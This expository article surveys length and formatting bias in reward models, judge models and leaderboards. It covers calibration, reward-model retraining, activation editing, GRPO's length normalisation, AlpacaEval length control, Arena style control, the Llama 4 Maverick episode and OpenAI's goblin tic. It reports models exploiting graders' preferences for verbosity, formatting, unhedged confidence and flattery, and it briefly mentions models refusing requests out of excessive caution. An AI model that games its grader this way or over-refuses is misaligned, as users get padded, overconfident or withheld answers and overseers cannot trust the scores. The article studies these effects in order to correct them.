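| Uncorrected | 254 | 58.6% | 267 | 57.4% |
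| Fixed length penalty | 227 | 57.7% | 250 | 57.8% |
| ODIN | 244 | 58.9% | 214 | 58.0% |
| Bias fitting | 174 | 62.2% | 189 | 59.5% |

Bias fitting shortened the trained models' answers by about 30%, and the answers won comparisons slightly more often. ODIN shortened Gemma's answers by a fifth but Qwen's by only 4%.

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, corrected a reward model's scores without changing the model. They fit a smooth curve of score against length to a large set of scored answers, giving most weight at each point to answers of similar length. From each answer's score, they then subtract the curve's value at that answer's length. Suppose answers of about 500 characters score 2.0 on average and answers of about 1,500 characters score 2.6. After the correction, a 500-character answer that scored 2.4 gets 0.4 and a 1,500-character answer that scored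 2.7 gets 0.1, so the shorter answer now ranks higher.

The method assumes that long and short answers are equally good on average. When the long ones are better, it lowers their scores too much. Huang and colleagues therefore added a constant that lets developers subtract only part of the curve. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues address the related case of users asking for a certain length. They train the reward model to treat that request separately from people's preferences about content.

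Huang and colleagues' experiment is close to an ideal causal test because its training runs differed only in how the reward scores treated length. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, both already tuned as assistants, each wrote five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts. A reward model scored the answers, and DPO trained each model on its own highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. The table shows the average number of characters per answer on AlpacaEval.

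| Model and reward model | Before DPO | Original scores | Fixed length penalty | Calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, FsfairX | 1,967 | 2,404 | 1,989 | 1,867 |
| Llama 3, GRM (8B) | 1,967 | 2,438 | 1,996 | 1,858 |
| Gemma 2, FsfairX | 1,521 | 2,365 | 1,491 | 1,798 |
| Gemma 2, GRM (8B) | 1,521 | 2,106 | 1,426 | 1,780 |

With the original scores, answers grew by 22% to 55%. Calibration eliminated the growth in Llama's answers and more than half of the growth in Gemma's. The models also kept their gains from training. Llama's length-corrected win rate with FsfairX rose from 23.9% before DPO to 41.8% with the original scores and 51.4% with the calibrated ones. DPO lowered average performance on eight standard benchmarks in every run, but by less with calibrated scores.

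Huang and colleagues also calibrated scores for layout, using the number of headers, lists and bold phrases in place of length. This raised the accuracy of 33 reward models on RewardBench by an average of 1.9 points, compared with 3.1 points when they calibrated for length. They didn't train a language model on the layout-calibrated scores, so the result doesn't show whether an assistant trained on them would use fewer lists.

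### Changing the reward model

Another approach is to train the reward model on pairs of answers that separate length from quality. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, generate two kinds of pairs. In the first, the answers have similar content but different lengths, so the reward model is trained on examples where extra length adds nothing. In the second, the answers have similar lengths but different content, so the reward model has to rely on content to choose between them. Kim and colleagues report less length bias in the scores and more concise answers from the language model trained with those scores.

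*RRM* (2024) had obtained a similar result by adding training pairs. In its augmented data, the preferred answers were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones, and language models trained with the resulting reward model wrote shorter answers than those trained with an ordinary one. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) instead changed the reward model's training objective to discourage it from relying on length, which worked better under PPO than adding a length penalty to an ordinary reward model. These results agree with those from Singhal and colleagues' run on balanced data. Both papers also tested language models trained with the modified reward models, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only the choices of their retrained reward models.

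Training pairs can target layout too. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) takes two answers to one question, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels the pair a tie. If only one answer has bullets, the reward model learns not to reward bullets in irrelevant answers, though it may still reward them in relevant ones.

Two papers from 2026 edit a reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a score. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, started with school maths problems and collected correct solutions in a concise version of about 170 words and a verbose one of about 480. They averaged the reward model's last-layer activations for each version and took the difference between the averages as the direction that represents verbosity. If **p** is that direction, scaled to length 1, and **h** the activation for a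 new answer, the correction is

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

This removes the component of **h** that lies along **p** and leaves the rest for the output layer to score.

Before the correction, an OpenAssistant reward model from 2023 favoured the verbose solutions, but several newer reward models were less likely to pick a correct solution over a wrong one if the correct one was verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to eliminate length bias. The correction reduced both biases. When five reward models each picked the best of 64 existing answers to a prompt, the correction lowered the average correlation between score and length from 0.10 to 0.04 in absolute value and raised the length-corrected win rate of the chosen answers for four of the five. Picking among existing answers does not train a model,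 so these results concern only the scores and the choices based on them.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, did train language models. They looked for neurons in the reward model whose activity rose or fell with any of five features: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold type and word overlap between question and answer. When the reward model scored a new answer, they set each of these neurons to its median activation. They then used the scores for DPO, much as Huang and colleagues did, and tested calibration for comparison. The second column shows how often the preferred answer in the resulting training data was the longer one, and the others give characters per answer on AlpacaEval.

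| Source of the labels | Longer answer preferred | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | – | 1,968 | 1,507 |
| FsfairX | 63.2% | 2,368 | 1,931 |
| FsfairX, calibrated | 41.7% | 1,929 | 1,522 |
| FsfairX, neurons edited | 63.4% | 2,345 | 1,923 |
| GRM (2B) | 54.9% | 2,193 | 1,779 |
| GRM (2B), calibrated | 52.7% | 2,119 | 1,659 |
| GRM (2B), neurons edited | 51.7% | 2,201 | 1,739 |
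| INF (70B) | 50.8% | 2,201 | 1,919 |

Editing the neurons hardly changed the length of the answers. In FsfairX, it hardly changed the labels either, perhaps because the researchers edited fewer than one neuron in a thousand. That edit was therefore too weak to count as evidence against the grader as the cause of the growth in length. Calibrating FsfairX changed the labels a great deal, and nearly all the growth disappeared, as it had for Llama in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

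The last row, for the much larger reward model INF, is harder to explain. INF preferred the longer answer about half the time, yet Llama's answers grew by 12% and Gemma's by 27%. With FsfairX, lengths stayed near their starting point only when the labels favoured the shorter answer. A grader choosing longer answers too often can't fully explain this growth. Perhaps the gap in length was larger when the longer answer won than when the shorter one did, which the percentages don't show. DPO may also contribute, because it compares sums over all the tokens in an answer, so a long answer can have more influence than a short one. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* cites a method by Lu and colleagues (2024) that changes DPO to correct for this.

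### When another habit grows instead

Shinoda and colleagues also counted bold markers and exclamation marks in Gemma's answers to a second set of questions. After DPO with the 2B version of GRM, the answers had 13.8 bold markers per 1,000 characters, up from 11.2 before training. Adding a length penalty made the answers shorter than before training but raised the figure to 15.3. Exclamation marks rose from 0.50 to 0.66 per answer. With FsfairX, neither feature increased in this way. These differences are small and have no error margins, but they suggest that correcting a grader for length can leave a model writing shorter answers with denser formatting.

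Lamparth and colleagues use the term *reward bias substitution* for this kind of outcome, in which a correction suppresses one feature and training then pushes the model towards another feature that the grader also rewards. They tested for it on Llama 3.2 3B, a small assistant model, with one of the Skywork V2 reward models. They trained the model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and ran each version four times.

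They then tested the trained models on general prompts for response length, on MMLU for multiple-choice knowledge, and on TriviaQA for short factual questions. On TriviaQA, the model also had to state how likely its answer was to be right. Calibration error is the average gap between that stated confidence and actual accuracy. The row on separating right from wrong gives the probability that the model is more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

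| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Separating right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The largest penalty made answers 17% shorter than they were after training without a penalty. The model also became more confident while getting many more factual questions wrong. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty must have caused both changes.

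Lamparth and colleagues suspect that the length penalty discouraged hedging. A phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" adds tokens. Fein and colleagues also found that all five of their reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged. When the correct answer was hedged, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. A model trained with a length penalty can therefore increase its reward by dropping hedges, both because the answer is shorter and because reward models tend to score unhedged answers higher.

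This explanation is plausible, but it covers only the smaller part of the change. The gap between confidence and accuracy was 19 percentage points wider with the largest penalty than with none, and 15 of those points came from lower accuracy and only four from higher confidence. The experiment doesn't show why a model that writes shorter answers would get fewer TriviaQA questions right when its multiple-choice score hasn't dropped. The size of the loss is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 29% to 52%.

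The penalty did more than remove a reward for length. Without it, answers grew by only 12 tokens, partly because the researchers capped them at 256 tokens during training and partly, perhaps, because this reward model has only a weak length bias. The smaller penalty brought the average slightly below its starting point, with changes in confidence and accuracy that were within or near the margin of error. Clear harm appeared when the larger penalty pushed answers well below their starting length. The researchers think that more runs might reveal harm from the smaller penalty as well.

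Models could also have replaced length with flattery. A separate analysis covered 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit users whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the user's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so a reward for brevity could favour flattery. In the GRPO runs, however, the models didn't become clearly more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user challenged it. Lamparth and colleagues also cite Miao and colleagues (2025), who used the same kind of length penalty with PPO on three other models. In that work, quality still declined late in training, and the models had begun to refuse requests out of excessive caution.

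A correction can also fail to remove length bias. When Lamparth and colleagues applied Huang and colleagues' calibration to five reward models, the correlation between score and length across all AlpacaEval answers fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer models now favoured shorter ones, and for three of them this bias was stronger than their original length bias in either direction. The calibration subtracts a curve of score against length. That curve also reflected differences between prompts, so subtracting it overcorrected comparisons between answers to the same prompt, which are the comparisons used in training. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers, the length-corrected win rate fell for two of them and rose for two others. The calibration worked much better on FsfairX, an older reward model with a stronger length bias.

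Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of test answers can't rule out such failures. They construct a case in which four starting models are trained with the same reward model and the same correction, so the test scores are identical. One model improves without side effects, one improves but acquires another bias, one acquires another bias without improving, and one gets worse. This can happen because training multiplies the probabilities of answers that the starting model already tends to write. A reward for brevity will make a model blunter if its short answers are mostly blunt assertions, but may make it more cautious if they are mostly cautious. Even a test that measured answer quality perfectly would miss the difference unless it examined what the trained models write.

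A survey of 30 papers on correcting biases in preference training found none that reported enough to show that a bias was removed without another replacing it. Many measure whether the trained model improved, but not whether features such as confidence and flattery changed along with length. The experiments above did produce shorter answers, but developers can't correct length and assume that everything else stays the same, because length is tied to hedging, detail and formatting in the answers a model writes, and these also affect the grader's scores.

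### Longer text when no grader favours length

Some training uses no reward model. For a maths problem with a known solution, a program can check the final answer and give 1 for a correct one and 0 for a wrong one. The program doesn't measure length, yet responses often grow longer during this training. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced part of the growth to a division in GRPO's formula.

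GRPO turns each reward into an *advantage*, *A*, which is positive for responses that beat their group's average and negative for the others. If one leaves out the terms that limit the size of each update, training tries to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} A_i \log \pi(y_{i,t}\mid x,\, y_{i,<t}),$$

where *G* is the number of responses in the group, |*yᵢ*| the number of tokens in response *i*, and *yᵢ,ₜ* its token at position *t*. The division by |*yᵢ*| spreads each response's advantage over its tokens.

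If two wrong responses, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, each have an advantage of −1, every token in the short response gets a weight of −1/100 and every token in the long one gets −1/1,000. Training therefore discourages each token of the long response only a tenth as strongly. When both responses are correct, each token in the short one gets ten times the encouragement, so the formula favours short correct responses and long wrong ones.

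Liu and colleagues' corrected version, Dr. GRPO, divides by the same constant for every response. If that constant is 1,000, each token in both wrong responses gets a weight of −0.001, so the long response now gets a total penalty of −1 and the short one −0.1. They also stopped dividing by the spread of rewards within the group, which affects how much weight each problem gets. In their comparison, ordinary GRPO kept lengthening responses even after the reward had stopped improving much. Dr. GRPO largely stopped this and made wrong responses much shorter, with about the same accuracy on maths tests.

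The same arithmetic applies when GRPO uses a reward model, because any answer that scores below its group's average has a negative advantage. Even if a developer removed all length bias from the reward model, the loss could still make poor answers longer.

But most of the text in Liu and colleagues' experiment is reasoning, which the model writes before its final answer. Extra reasoning can help solve a problem, and many products hide the reasoning or show only a summary. The checker evaluates only the final result, so it doesn't particularly encourage the model to present that result under headings. Longer reasoning therefore isn't evidence that the visible reply will be longer. The experiment shows that text can grow without a grader that favors longer text, but it doesn't explain the bulleted answer about sugar.

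The grader's effect on the length of visible answers during preference training is clearest when the grader has a strong length bias, as FsfairX does. The growth under INF's evenly split labels probably has another cause, possibly the training loss. None of these corrections produced a terse assistant. Calibration returned Llama 3 to its starting length of about 1,900 characters per answer, or roughly 300 words. Meta had already trained that model on examples and preferences, so its starting length could reflect an earlier grader, the style of its example answers, or both. Removing a bias from the latest round of training can't show which.

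## Length and style in leaderboards and automatic judging

Graders also influence assistants outside training. Developers use them to choose which version of a model to release, and customers use leaderboards to choose between assistants. If the grader favours long, formatted answers, a version that has only learned to write more will look like an improvement. This happened on two widely used tests, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, and the people who run them have tried to correct for it statistically.

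### A length term in AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval gives the same 805 instructions to the model under test and to a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. A judge model, also GPT-4 Turbo, estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. The benchmark's developers randomised the order of the two answers. They didn't correct for length at first because, in the data they examined, people's preference for longer answers was similar to the judge's. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, though, models could exploit the judge's preference much further than they could have exploited people's.

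Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore estimated what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. Like Stiennon and colleagues in 2020, they fitted a logistic regression with a term for length:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right).$$

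Here *m* is the tested model, *b* the baseline, θ a model's general strength, ℓ the length of its answer and *s* the standard deviation of the length differences. The last term allows for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. Because tanh levels off, the first standard deviation of extra length adds 0.76φ to the sum and the second adds only another 0.20φ. After fitting the regression, the researchers delete the length term and average the predictions over all the instructions.

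Suppose a model is slightly weaker than the baseline, with θ_m − θ_b at −0.4, but its answers are always one standard deviation longer. If φ is 0.8 and the instruction term is zero, the length term adds 0.61, which raises the model's predicted win rate from 40% at equal length to 55%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling several models either to be as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information, or to answer in as much detail as possible. The table shows the models' win rates in percent.

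| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Standard: raw | Standard: controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |

Changing one sentence in the prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by up to 41 points, and the correction reduced that range to about ten. On the raw scores, telling Claude 2.1 to give more detail put it well ahead of GPT-4. With the correction, the same instruction only brought it level. The concise versions of three of the four models still score clearly lower than the standard ones. The concise answers may have left out something useful, or the correction may be incomplete.

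The correction also reordered the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. The largest losses were among open models that had gone through preference training. One Mistral model trained with DPO, whose published answers were the best of 16 attempts, gave answers over a quarter longer than the baseline's and fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with the idea that developers of open models exploited the benchmark's length bias, intentionally or not.

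### Style control on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, visitors ask two unnamed models the same question and vote for the better answer. The site ranks models by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these votes. In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked far higher than many people expected, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* attributed this to GPT-4o mini's frequent use of lists and line breaks, and to Claude refusing too many requests.

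The group that ran the site measured the effect of style in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a regression that adds four style terms to the usual model strengths:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_{k=1}^{4}\gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}\right).$$

The four features *f* are the number of tokens, lists, headers and bold phrases. Dividing by the sum makes each difference proportional, so 20 extra tokens count for more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one. The β values then rank the models with style held equal. The Arena regression uses the same four coefficients for every model, whereas AlpacaEval fits a separate length effect for each.

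| Terms included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and layout | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Layout only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins about 56% of the time when the models are otherwise equal, assuming that normalising gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, as it usually does. The same lead in lists gives a win rate below 51%. Without a length term, the coefficient for lists is more than three times as large, because answers with more lists are usually longer. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant factor and layout was secondary.

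That is nearly the reverse of Bharadwaj and colleagues' result, in which people liked structure but not padding. Longer answers in the Arena votes often contain more content, and the length coefficient of 0.249 includes the effect of that content. It therefore measures how well length predicts a vote, not how much voters like padding.

The next table shows how some ranks changed. Several models can share a rank.

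| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Layout controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Controlling for layout helped Claude 3 Opus much more than controlling for length did, which suggests that its answers were plain as well as short. On the site's harder prompts, it rose from 14th to 7th and GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th, so style also affected votes on difficult questions. Style had helped some weaker models more than it had helped ChatGPT-4o-latest, which stayed first or tied for first on both lists.

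Chatbot Arena later became a company, LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. Arena still uses the style correction. Its *FAQ* describes the Bradley-Terry model as easy to extend with further features, "which we use for style control". Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records one exception, made in August 2025, when ordinary Bradley-Terry became the default for models that search the web because style affected those votes differently from votes on ordinary chat. This implies that the style-controlled ranking was already the default for chat.

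Arena has since added terms to its regression for two biases unrelated to length. In May 2026 it began counting votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary conversations with a single model. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also controls for style.

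Developers can still use the votes to choose a style. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, allows a company to test several unreleased variants of a model under anonymous labels. Arena then shares the results privately, along with conversation data that the company can use to improve its models. If voters favour the most elaborate variant, the company has a reason to release it, even if the public ranking later corrects for its length.

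### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, on 5 April 2025. At about the same time, a version of Maverick different from the downloadable one reached second place on Chatbot Arena, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* describes this version as a variation optimised for conversation, and some researchers accused Meta of trying to manipulate the leaderboard.

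LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and adding the released version to the site. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "customized" for human preference. The released version entered the ranking in 32nd place, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. That put it below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which were much older. Arena's current rules require a company that lists a model before its release to confirm in writing that the public will get the same model.

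The published comparisons made it possible to measure how the two versions differed. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, gave the released model the prompts that the experimental one had answered. For each pair of answers, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash which one showed a given trait more strongly, with the option of choosing both or neither. They then calculated a measure called strength:

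$$\text{strength} = (2p - 1) \times \text{relevance},$$

where relevance is the share of pairs in which Gemini chose one answer, and *p* is the share of those choices that went to the experimental model. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that the trait doesn't distinguish the two versions.

| Trait | Strength in the experimental version |
|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.96 |
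| More enthusiastic tone | 0.95 |
| Engages more actively with the user | 0.95 |
| More personal pronouns | 0.94 |
| Follows the requested format more strictly | −0.14 |
| More formal language | −0.37 |
| More concise | −0.75 |

A strength of 0.97 means that Gemini picked the experimental version as more verbose in at least 98.5% of the pairs where it made a choice. Few differences between language models are this consistent. The experimental version was also slightly worse at following the format a user had asked for.

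With style control switched on, the experimental model dropped only from second place to fifth, The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reported. That was still well above where the released model ended up. Some of the remaining gap could come from enthusiasm and friendliness, which the four style terms don't measure. The special training could also have made the answers better. Rank alone can't separate these explanations, and ranks can exaggerate small score differences when many models are close together.

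Also in April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the regression with terms for the number of emoji and for how positive or negative an answer sounds. But a developer can find a new way to please voters faster than a leaderboard can add a term for it. LMArena later published its ranking code as *Arena-Rank*. Its example output, which was fitted without style terms, still had the experimental Maverick in the top ten.

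### What voters and judge models reward

Findeis and colleagues used the same measure to study voters' choices. Here a positive strength means that the answer showing more of a trait won more often. In 10,000 Arena conversations from summer 2024, the strongest traits were structured formatting, at 0.17, and verbosity, at 0.16. Factual correctness, as Gemini judged it, came third at 0.11, followed by examples and confident statements at 0.10 each. Concise answers and answers that admitted uncertainty tended to lose, with strengths of −0.09 and −0.05.

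If Gemini had made a choice in every pair, 0.16 would mean that the more verbose answer won 58% of the time. The method tests one trait at a time, so the results for formatting and verbosity each include some of the other's effect, which makes the two look equally important here. The same overlap raised the coefficient for lists when LMSYS left length out of its regression. Findeis and colleagues stress that these are correlations, and that voters may not have meant to reward any particular trait.

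A second dataset, MultiPref, lets researchers compare people directly with a judge model. Each of its 10,000 pairs of answers has two judgments from experts, two from non-experts and one from GPT-4 Turbo. The human judgments came from many people, each of whom judged only some of the pairs.

| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30–0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
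| More structured formatting | 0.22–0.23 | 0.25–0.26 | 0.29 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.15–0.16 | 0.16–0.17 | 0.21 |
| More concise | −0.26 to −0.27 | −0.31 to −0.32 | −0.32 |

GPT-4 Turbo favoured longer answers about as strongly as the non-experts did, and the experts favoured them less. Its preference for layout was slightly stronger than either human group's. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the judge model, and to a lesser extent the non-experts, may follow simpler rules of thumb. If so, replacing GPT-4 Turbo with ordinary raters would have done little to reduce the preference for long answers, while recruiting experts would have reduced it somewhat. But the experts still favoured longer answers, and some of those answers must have been better.

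GPT-4 Turbo is now an old judge, and newer judges may have little length bias, as several newer reward models do. Some of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested even penalised correct but wordy solutions, and judges could do the same. The regression in length-controlled AlpacaEval could handle a judge that penalised length, because φ would be negative and removing the length term would raise the scores of wordy models. A fixed penalty per token would make the bias against long answers worse.

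Using several judges is a weaker safeguard. Dubois and colleagues repeated their comparison with Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges, and the order of the main models stayed the same. Claude 3 Opus rated GPT-4 Turbo above itself. This eases the worry that judges favor their own answers, but judges with the same style preferences would also agree with one another.

Voters' tastes have not led every developer to format answers the same way. Findeis and colleagues gave 500 Arena prompts to successive Claude, GPT and Gemini models, up to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.3 Chat and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and compared each with GPT-4o. The models had become more alike in how often they complimented the user, but they still differed noticeably in their use of bold and italic type, even within one company's range. Developers evidently have some freedom over how much formatting their assistants use.

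### When longer answers are better

The main objection to these corrections is that they also remove credit for real quality. Suppose a model wins 65% of the time because its answers contain two more correct facts than its rival's, and stating those facts takes 100 more tokens. If facts and tokens always increase together, a regression can attribute the whole advantage to length and predict a 50% win rate at equal length.

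LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of reasoning questions, where working through the steps can make an answer both longer and more likely to be right. It hoped to run randomised trials of length and layout, which would avoid the problem if the experimenters could vary length without changing the content. Reber and colleagues' rewriting experiments showed that this is difficult.

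A more practical version of the objection is that a developer could exploit the regression by cutting most of a model's answers down to a few characters and leaving intact only the ones that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The short answers lose, and the regression attributes their losses to length rather than to missing content. It then predicts that the model would do very well if its answers were as long as the baseline's. When Dubois and colleagues truncated GPT-4's answers in this way, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%.

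They reduced the problem by penalising large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model before it attributes them to length. The manipulated answers then scored 12.2%, still more than three times their raw win rate, while scores for ordinary models hardly changed. A simpler correction, which averages the win rate when the model's answer is longer and the win rate when it is shorter, did much worse. The same manipulation raised that score by 40.8 points.

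The best evidence for length control is that it made AlpacaEval agree better with human votes. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the p-value for the improvement was 0.07, so it could be partly luck. Agreement would probably have fallen if the correction had mainly removed credit for useful content. But Arena's voters also tended to choose longer answers, and in early 2024 the site didn't yet correct for that. The higher correlation suggests that GPT-4 Turbo had overvalued length compared with these voters, but doesn't show whether the voters overvalued it too.

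A length-controlled score also measures something narrower than many leaderboard readers expect. It estimates which model would win if both wrote the same amount, but users get answers at whatever length each model produces. A model may be more useful on a complicated question because it writes more, and a model that wins at equal length may still annoy users by answering a simple question in three paragraphs. Publishing the raw and controlled scores together, as LMSYS did in 2024, at least shows how much a model's position depends on the correction.

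Arena has also begun to measure what users do after they get an answer. Its leaderboard for agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, opened in June 2026 and uses signals such as whether users download the resulting files, ask for another attempt or express disapproval. A neat layout should influence whether someone keeps a file less than it influences a quick vote between two answers. So far, Arena uses these signals to rank models on agent tasks, while its ranking for ordinary chat still depends on votes.

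## Whether a rewarded style behaves like a character trait

A character trait appears in many situations and comes with related behaviour. A conscientious colleague checks the figures in a report and also rereads her emails before sending them. A verbal tic, such as saying "basically" all the time, can appear in just as many situations, but it doesn't help predict much else about the speaker.

Finding long, formatted answers everywhere therefore doesn't show that they express a trait. Better evidence would be training that made answers longer and also strengthened other habits of a thorough explainer. Only some of the relevant experiments measure length. Most are about other rewarded habits, such as flattery or cheating on programming tests, and the best-documented case is about a single word.

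### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal habit to its cause. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. The check included "goblin" and "gremlin" because a safety researcher had noticed a few uses of both words in the model's metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The level didn't seem alarming at the time, but mentions of these creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4.

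ChatGPT then let users choose a personality, such as "Nerdy", whose system prompt described an enthusiastic mentor who undercuts pretension with playful language. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per answer as in other answers.

A prompt that asks for playful language will produce some odd metaphors even if training doesn't encourage them. But goblins had become more common from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The preference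 was therefore consistent across most datasets, but the percentage doesn't measure how large it was.

The reward applied only to answers written with the Nerdy prompt. Yet OpenAI found that, during training, use of the words grew by nearly the same proportion in answers without the prompt. The absolute increases could still have been very different. For example, if mentions of goblins rose from 80 to 160 per 10,000 Nerdy answers, they might have risen from one to two per 10,000 ordinary answers.

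OpenAI thinks that later training can spread such a habit. Developers reuse answers from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the model learns the habit by imitating them. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become tic words too, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The search shows that the reused answers could have spread the habit. OpenAI doesn't describe a training run that kept the reward but left those answers out, so we don't know how much each contributed.

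OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered out training examples with creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. That model never had a Nerdy option, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. For Codex, OpenAI added a written instruction to suppress them.

### The character or only the tic

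Goblin mentions continued after the Nerdy personality they came from was retired, as one would expect of a verbal tic. But OpenAI counted only words, so its figures don't show whether the rest of the Nerdy character also spread. To find out, someone would have to check whether ordinary answers became more playful or more enthusiastic about science.

There are hints that the model learned something broader than a single word. Users had complained that it was overfamiliar before anyone counted its uses of "goblin", though OpenAI doesn't attribute the overfamiliarity to the Nerdy reward. Unless the reward also happened to favour "raccoon" and "pigeon", the model's use of those words suggests that it had picked up a general habit of putting creatures in metaphors, though even that is much narrower than a personality.

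The equal growth rates are a further clue. A language model gives each possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose training adds the same amount, δ, to the score of "goblin" in every context. If *p* is the word's probability before training and *p*′ its probability afterwards, then

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{\delta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Adding a constant δ to a rare word's logit multiplies the word's probability by nearly the same factor everywhere. A δ of 0.7 about doubles it, whether the answer is nerdy or not. A general boost to the word would therefore produce equal proportional growth in both kinds of answer, with no change in character.

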